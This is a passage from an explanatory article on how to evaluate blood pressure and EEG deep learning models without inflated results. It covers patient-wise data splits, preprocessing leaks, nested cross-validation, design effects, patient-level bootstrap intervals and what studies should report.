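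| Claim about the network | Test data | Split | Mistake that makes the error too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works on later recordings from its training patients | Later recordings from those patients | By time, with a gap between training and test | Drawing test segments at random from the training recordings |
| It works on new patients who supply a few reference readings | Readings taken after calibration, from patients absent from training | By patient, then by time within each test patient | Counting the calibration readings in the score |
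| It works on new patients without any readings | All segments from patients absent from training | By patient | Choosing the network version by its error on the test patients |
| It works in a new hospital or on a new device | Patients from a hospital or device absent from training | By hospital or device | Tuning the network on the test hospital's data |

Splitting segments at random makes the test too easy, even for a claim about known patients. In the exchange published by Little and colleagues, Saeb's team points out that this split lets a model use a patient's later records to predict an earlier one, which no device can do. For claims about new hospitals, Gaël Varoquaux describes a brain imaging study that held out whole sites to test whether its diagnoses carried over to new ones.

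### When does cross-validation give the right error?

Cross-validation holds out each part of a dataset in turn and averages the errors. This estimate is right on average if held-out segments relate to their training data the same way future segments will. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) derived this condition for squared error, and *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) extended it to other error measures and to deep networks.

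Correlation between training and test segments is therefore a problem only when the recordings the network will be used on won't share it. Suppose a patient's blood pressure depends on a personal level and on a shift that affects the whole day. In a random split, a test segment shares both the patient and the day with some training segments. A recording of the same patient tomorrow will share only the patient, and a recording from a new patient will share neither. The random split gives the right error only for filling gaps in recordings the network has already trained on, which is close to what PulseDB's calibration-based test does.

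For squared error, the true error exceeds the cross-validation estimate by

$$2\,\big[\text{Cov}(\hat{y}, y)_{\text{held-out}} - \text{Cov}(\hat{y}, y)_{\text{future}}\big]$$

where the covariance measures how strongly the estimates and the reference values rise and fall together. Consider a network that finds the training patient with the most similar signal and outputs that patient's usual SBP. In a random split it finds the right person, so the covariance is the variance between patients, $\sigma_a^2$. For a new patient it has to pick somebody else. If the resemblance is unrelated to blood pressure, the covariance is zero and the true squared error is $2\sigma_a^2$ higher than the estimate.

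With PulseDB's standard deviations of 17.15 mmHg between patients and 13.4 mmHg within them, this network would have a root mean square error of 13.4 mmHg in the random split and 27.7 mmHg on new patients. A global baseline would have an error of 21.8 mmHg in both cases, so the network would beat it in the random split but do worse on new patients.

Yuval and Rosset suggest estimating this difference and adding it to the cross-validation result. Their correction needs a statistical model of how patients differ, and it assumes the network's outputs have the same distribution for known and new patients. That assumption may fail, because a network may give less extreme estimates for unfamiliar signals. If the dataset identifies its patients, holding some of them out for testing is simpler and needs neither the model nor the assumption.

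The choice of split does not always matter much. Hornung and colleagues simulated data in 10 or 50 clusters, such as households. When every feature varied freely within a cluster, random and cluster-wise splits gave almost the same error. When one feature had the same value throughout a cluster, it helped identify the cluster, and the random split often gave a much lower error, especially with only 10 clusters. Arterial stiffness probably helps identify the patient from a PPG in a similar way, so blood pressure researchers should expect the split to matter.

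### The procedure

For a claim about new patients, the steps are:

1. **Resolve patient identities.** Find all records that belong to the same person, including records from different admissions and different datasets. The Sensors dataset, which Moulaeifard and colleagues used as an external test, comes from MIMIC-III, as does part of PulseDB. Some people may therefore be in both.
2. **Assign whole patients to sets.** Divide the patients into training, validation and test sets before cutting the recordings into segments. Then check that the sets have similar ages and blood pressures.
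3. **Fit all preprocessing on the training patients.** This includes scaling constants, the choice of features and the thresholds for signal quality. Apply the same values to everyone else.
4. **Choose the stopping point on the validation patients.** Keep the version of the network with the lowest error on them, and use the same patients to choose its size and settings.
5. **Test once.** Fix the network and every rule for excluding data, then calculate the errors on the test patients.

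The last step is hard to follow in practice. Saeb's team calls the hidden reuse of test data the most important problem with subject-wise testing, because a developer who tries something on the test set learns from the result. They recommend isolating the test data from the start or repeating the study under a plan registered in advance. Public benchmarks make the problem worse. Every team that uses PulseDB's standard calibration-free test evaluates on the same 279 patients, so a team that adopts the method with the best published result has already used those patients to choose its method.

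### Leaks through preprocessing

A study can keep its training and test patients separate and still leak information between them. Potail and colleagues say this can happen when normalisation, feature selection or quality thresholds are based on the full dataset.

Normalisation is harmless if it uses only the segment itself, since a watch can rescale each 10 seconds of signal in the same way, but using a test patient's labels causes serious problems. Suppose a researcher subtracts each patient's average SBP from the labels, trains a network on the differences, and adds the averages back to the estimates before calculating the error. A network that always outputs zero would then score as well as the per-patient baseline, even though the study describes its test patients as unseen.

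Feature selection can make a feature look predictive when it is not. With 40 patients and 1,000 features unrelated to blood pressure, the feature most strongly correlated with the patients' average SBP will have a correlation of about 0.5 in magnitude by chance. If the researcher picks this feature using all 40 patients before starting a subject-wise cross-validation, the correlation will also appear in the held-out patients, because their data were used to select the feature. The researcher has to repeat the selection inside each fold, using only that fold's training patients.

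Quality thresholds affect which segments a study includes. A researcher who tries five thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest test error has lowered that error partly by choosing easier segments.

### Stopping on the test patients

In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of omitting separate validation patients. They compared more than 100,000 trained networks on three EEG tasks, including detecting Parkinson's disease in 81 people and distinguishing between Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy ageing in the public dementia dataset described earlier.

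In ordinary leave-one-subject-out evaluation, Del Pup and colleagues stopped each training run when the network did best on the held-out person, then reported its accuracy on that same person, as many published studies do. In the nested version, they chose the stopping point using a different person's data. The table gives the median accuracy across people. The nested values are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

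| Network, smallest to largest | Parkinson's, ordinary | Parkinson's, nested | Dementia, ordinary | Dementia, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | 99% | 88% | 88% | 63% |
| EEGNet | 98% | 77% | 94% | 60% |
| DeepConvNet | 100% | 82% | 91% | 52% |
| T-ResNet | 91% | 70% | 74% | 45% |

In every column, the training and test sets contained different people, so a check for shared patients would not catch these inflated results. The nested networks trained on only one person fewer, which cannot explain such large drops. The ordinary evaluation also ranked the wrong networks first. ShallowConvNet came second and third there, but first in both nested tests.

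The accuracies from the nested evaluation may be somewhat too low, because validation data from one person is a poor guide to when to stop training. But when Del Pup and colleagues used groups of people for both validation and testing, the ordinary evaluation still usually gave higher accuracy.

### Nested cross-validation and its cost

Nested cross-validation has two loops. With 100 patients and ten groups in each loop, the outer loop holds out 10 patients for testing. The inner loop holds out 9 of the remaining 90 for validation and trains a network on the other 81. It repeats this for each of its ten validation groups before the outer loop moves on to the next 10 test patients, so the whole procedure trains 100 networks.

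If both loops hold out one person at a time, $N$ patients require $N(N-1)$ networks. That is 380 for 20 patients, 7,656 for the 88 people in the dementia dataset and almost 7.8 million for the 2,785 patients in PulseDB's main sets. Del Pup and colleagues suggest the following compromise:

| Patients in the dataset | Test sets | Validation sets | Networks to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | One patient each | One patient each | Up to 380 |
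| 21 to 50 | One patient each | Ten groups | Up to 500 |
| More than 50 | Ten groups | Ten groups | 100 |

Researchers disagree about leaving out one person at a time. Miltiadous and colleagues favour it because it uses nearly all the data for training and tests everybody once. Varoquaux advises against it because a test set of one person gives a poor estimate of the error, and recommends repeated splits that hold out 10 to 20% of the data. Leaving out one person is workable for blood pressure, because researchers can calculate an MAE for each patient and average them. It suits diagnosis less well, because calculating an AUC requires people with and without the disease, and each test set contains only one person.

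A large dataset such as PulseDB, with 279 test patients, can use one fixed split instead of cross-validation, so the model needs to be trained only once. In a small dataset, the result of a single split depends too much on which people are in each set. For some people in the EEG study, changing only the validation person moved accuracy across almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Del Pup and colleagues calculated that picking the best validation person for each test person would have given DeepConvNet median accuracies of 100% for Parkinson's disease and 99% for dementia. Researchers should therefore fix the splits in advance or report the results of all of them.

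### Why patients set the precision

PulseDB's calibration-free test has 111,600 segments, but its result is less precise than it would be if each segment came from a different patient. If a network reads 15 mmHg too high on one segment from a patient, it will probably read too high on that patient's other segments too, so the hundredth segment from a patient adds little information about how the network does on other people.

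Write $m$ for the number of segments per patient, $n$ for the number of patients, $s$ for the standard deviation of the errors and $\rho$ for the correlation between two errors from the same patient. The variance of the mean error is

$$\text{Var}(\text{ME}) = \frac{s^2}{nm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation within patients increases the variance. Dividing the number of segments by it gives the number of independent segments that would be equally informative. With 400 segments per patient and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 399 \times 0.5 = 200.5$, so the 111,600 segments are as informative as about 557 independent ones.

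| Patients | Segments per patient | Segments in total | Equivalent independent segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 279 | 4 | 1,116 | 446 |
| 279 | 40 | 11,160 | 544 |
| 279 | 400 | 111,600 | 557 |
| 558 | 400 | 223,200 | 1,113 |
| 2,790 | 40 | 111,600 | 5,444 |

Recording ten times as many segments from the same 279 patients raises the effective sample size only from 544 to 557, and no number of segments from these patients could raise it above $n/\rho = 558$. Spreading the same 111,600 segments over ten times as many patients would make it almost ten times as large.

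The value of 0.5 is an assumption, so researchers should estimate $\rho$ from their own errors. For a global baseline, $\rho$ equals the share of the variance that comes from differences between patients. That share is 62% for SBP in PulseDB, which would make the 111,600 segments equivalent to about 449 independent ones. If $\rho$ were 0.2, they would be equivalent to 1,381.

XResNet1d101 had an MAE of 13.97 mmHg on this test, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17.5 mmHg if the errors are normal. Treating the segments as independent would give a 95% interval of ±0.1 mmHg around its mean error. Accounting for the design effect widens the interval to about ±1.5 mmHg. The interval for the MAE depends on the correlation between a patient's absolute errors. If that correlation is also 0.5, the interval is about ±0.9 mmHg. Four networks in the benchmark have SBP MAEs between 13.71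 and 14.12 mmHg, so we cannot tell which network is best from these figures alone.

### Confidence intervals by resampling patients

The formula assumes that every patient supplies the same number of segments. The patient-level bootstrap does not, and it also works for the MAE and other measures. It has four steps:

1. Draw as many patients as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
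2. Keep all the segments of each drawn patient, and include them twice if the patient was drawn twice.
3. Recalculate the error measure.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

*ObGynLongBench* is a benchmark of medical decisions based on patient records, and *ObGynLongBench* (2026) gives the formula for accuracy when patients supply different numbers of cases. For the MAE, draw $b$ gives

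$$\text{MAE}^{(b)} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m_{i_k}} |e_{i_k j}|}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} m_{i_k}}$$

where $i_k$ is the $k$-th patient drawn, $m_{i_k}$ is that patient's number of segments and $e_{i_k j}$ is the error on segment $j$.

Drawing individual segments rather than whole patients would break up the groups of similar errors and make the interval too narrow. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) gives this reason for drawing whole patients with all their images. With the design effect of 200.5, an interval for the mean error based on segments would be about 14 times too narrow. Moulaeifard and colleagues compared their networks with 1,000 resamples of each test set but do not say whether they drew segments or patients, so readers cannot tell how far to trust the significance marks in their tables.

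Two networks tested on the same patients need a paired comparison. In each draw, the researcher calculates both networks' errors on the same patients and records the difference. If both networks do badly on the same people, those people hardly affect the difference, so the comparison can detect a smaller gap than two separate intervals could. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) uses this method for 38 series of tumour measurements from 26 patients. It also warns against counting repeated training runs as extra test data. Ten runs from different random starting points show how stable the training is, but they don't add to the 26 patients in the test.

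Resampling works poorly with few patients or near-perfect scores. If a classifier diagnoses all 20 test patients correctly, every resample gives 100% and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, a formula for proportions, would run from 84% to 100%. In the simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), the basic bootstrap was among the least accurate methods. Adding an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the data before resampling made the bootstrap more accurate.

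Anglin found that formulas such as the Wilson interval need two corrections when the data include several records per person. The first replaces the number of records with the equivalent number of independent records. The second widens the interval when there are few people. With five people, as in the part of DeepBeat's test set without atrial fibrillation, the usual multiplier for a mean's confidence interval rises from 1.96 to 2.78.

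Researchers also have to decide whether to average errors over segments or over patients. The two averages are the same in PulseDB's main tests, where every patient supplies the same number of segments, but they differ in home recordings, where one person may supply thousands. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026), a study of medical image analysis, treats averaging within each patient first as measuring a different quantity from averaging over all samples at once. A study that makes a claim about the typical new patient should weight each patient equally.

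### What to report

Potail and colleagues list the minimum details that a cuffless blood pressure study should give. The table combines their list with the points above.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Patients | The number of patients and segments in each set, the range of segments per patient, and how many patients the study excluded |
| Calibration | The number and type of reference readings, the time from calibration to each test reading, and what triggers a new calibration |
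| Baselines | The errors of the global and per-patient baselines, and of repeating the last reading if the device uses calibration |
| Overall error | ME, SDE and MAE, with intervals from resampling patients |
| Spread between patients | The median and the 90th percentile of the patients' own MAEs |
| Pressure ranges | ME and SDE for low, normal, elevated and high pressures |
| Subgroups | The same errors by age, sex, skin tone and illness, with the number of patients in each group |
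| Rejected segments | The share that the quality check removed, by patient and by activity |

The spread of errors between patients matters because the average may not match any patient's error. If one device has an MAE of 8 mmHg for every patient, and another has 5 mmHg for 80% of patients and 20 mmHg for the rest, both have an overall MAE of 8 mmHg. But the 90th percentile of per-patient MAE is 8 mmHg for the first device and 20 mmHg for the second.

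Rejecting segments can hide errors in a similar way. Suppose a device rejects 300 of 1,000 segments, mostly from people who are walking. If its MAE is 6 mmHg on the segments it keeps and would have been 15 mmHg on the rejected ones, the study reports 6 mmHg instead of 8.7. Rejecting bad signals is sensible, but users need to know how often they will get no reading.

Each subgroup's error needs its own interval. Twenty patients over age 80 with 400 segments each provide 8,000 segments, but at a $\rho$ of 0.5 these carry only as much information as about 40 independent segments.

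A record-wise result can be useful next to the subject-wise one if the paper labels it clearly. Little's advice is to run both, because an unexpected gap between them suggests that the model identifies individual patients. The permutation test for identity can then check this directly.

The intended use determines which of these figures matters most. According to Potail and colleagues, the maker of a wellness device that displays trends has to show that its readings move in the right direction in everyday conditions. A home device that prompts users to confirm high readings with a cuff has to detect high blood pressure reliably, and its maker should report how often it raises a false alarm. If doctors will use the readings to adjust medication, the device has to be accurate in mmHg throughout the hypertensive range and stay accurate between calibrations, and its maker needs evidence that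 patients benefit.
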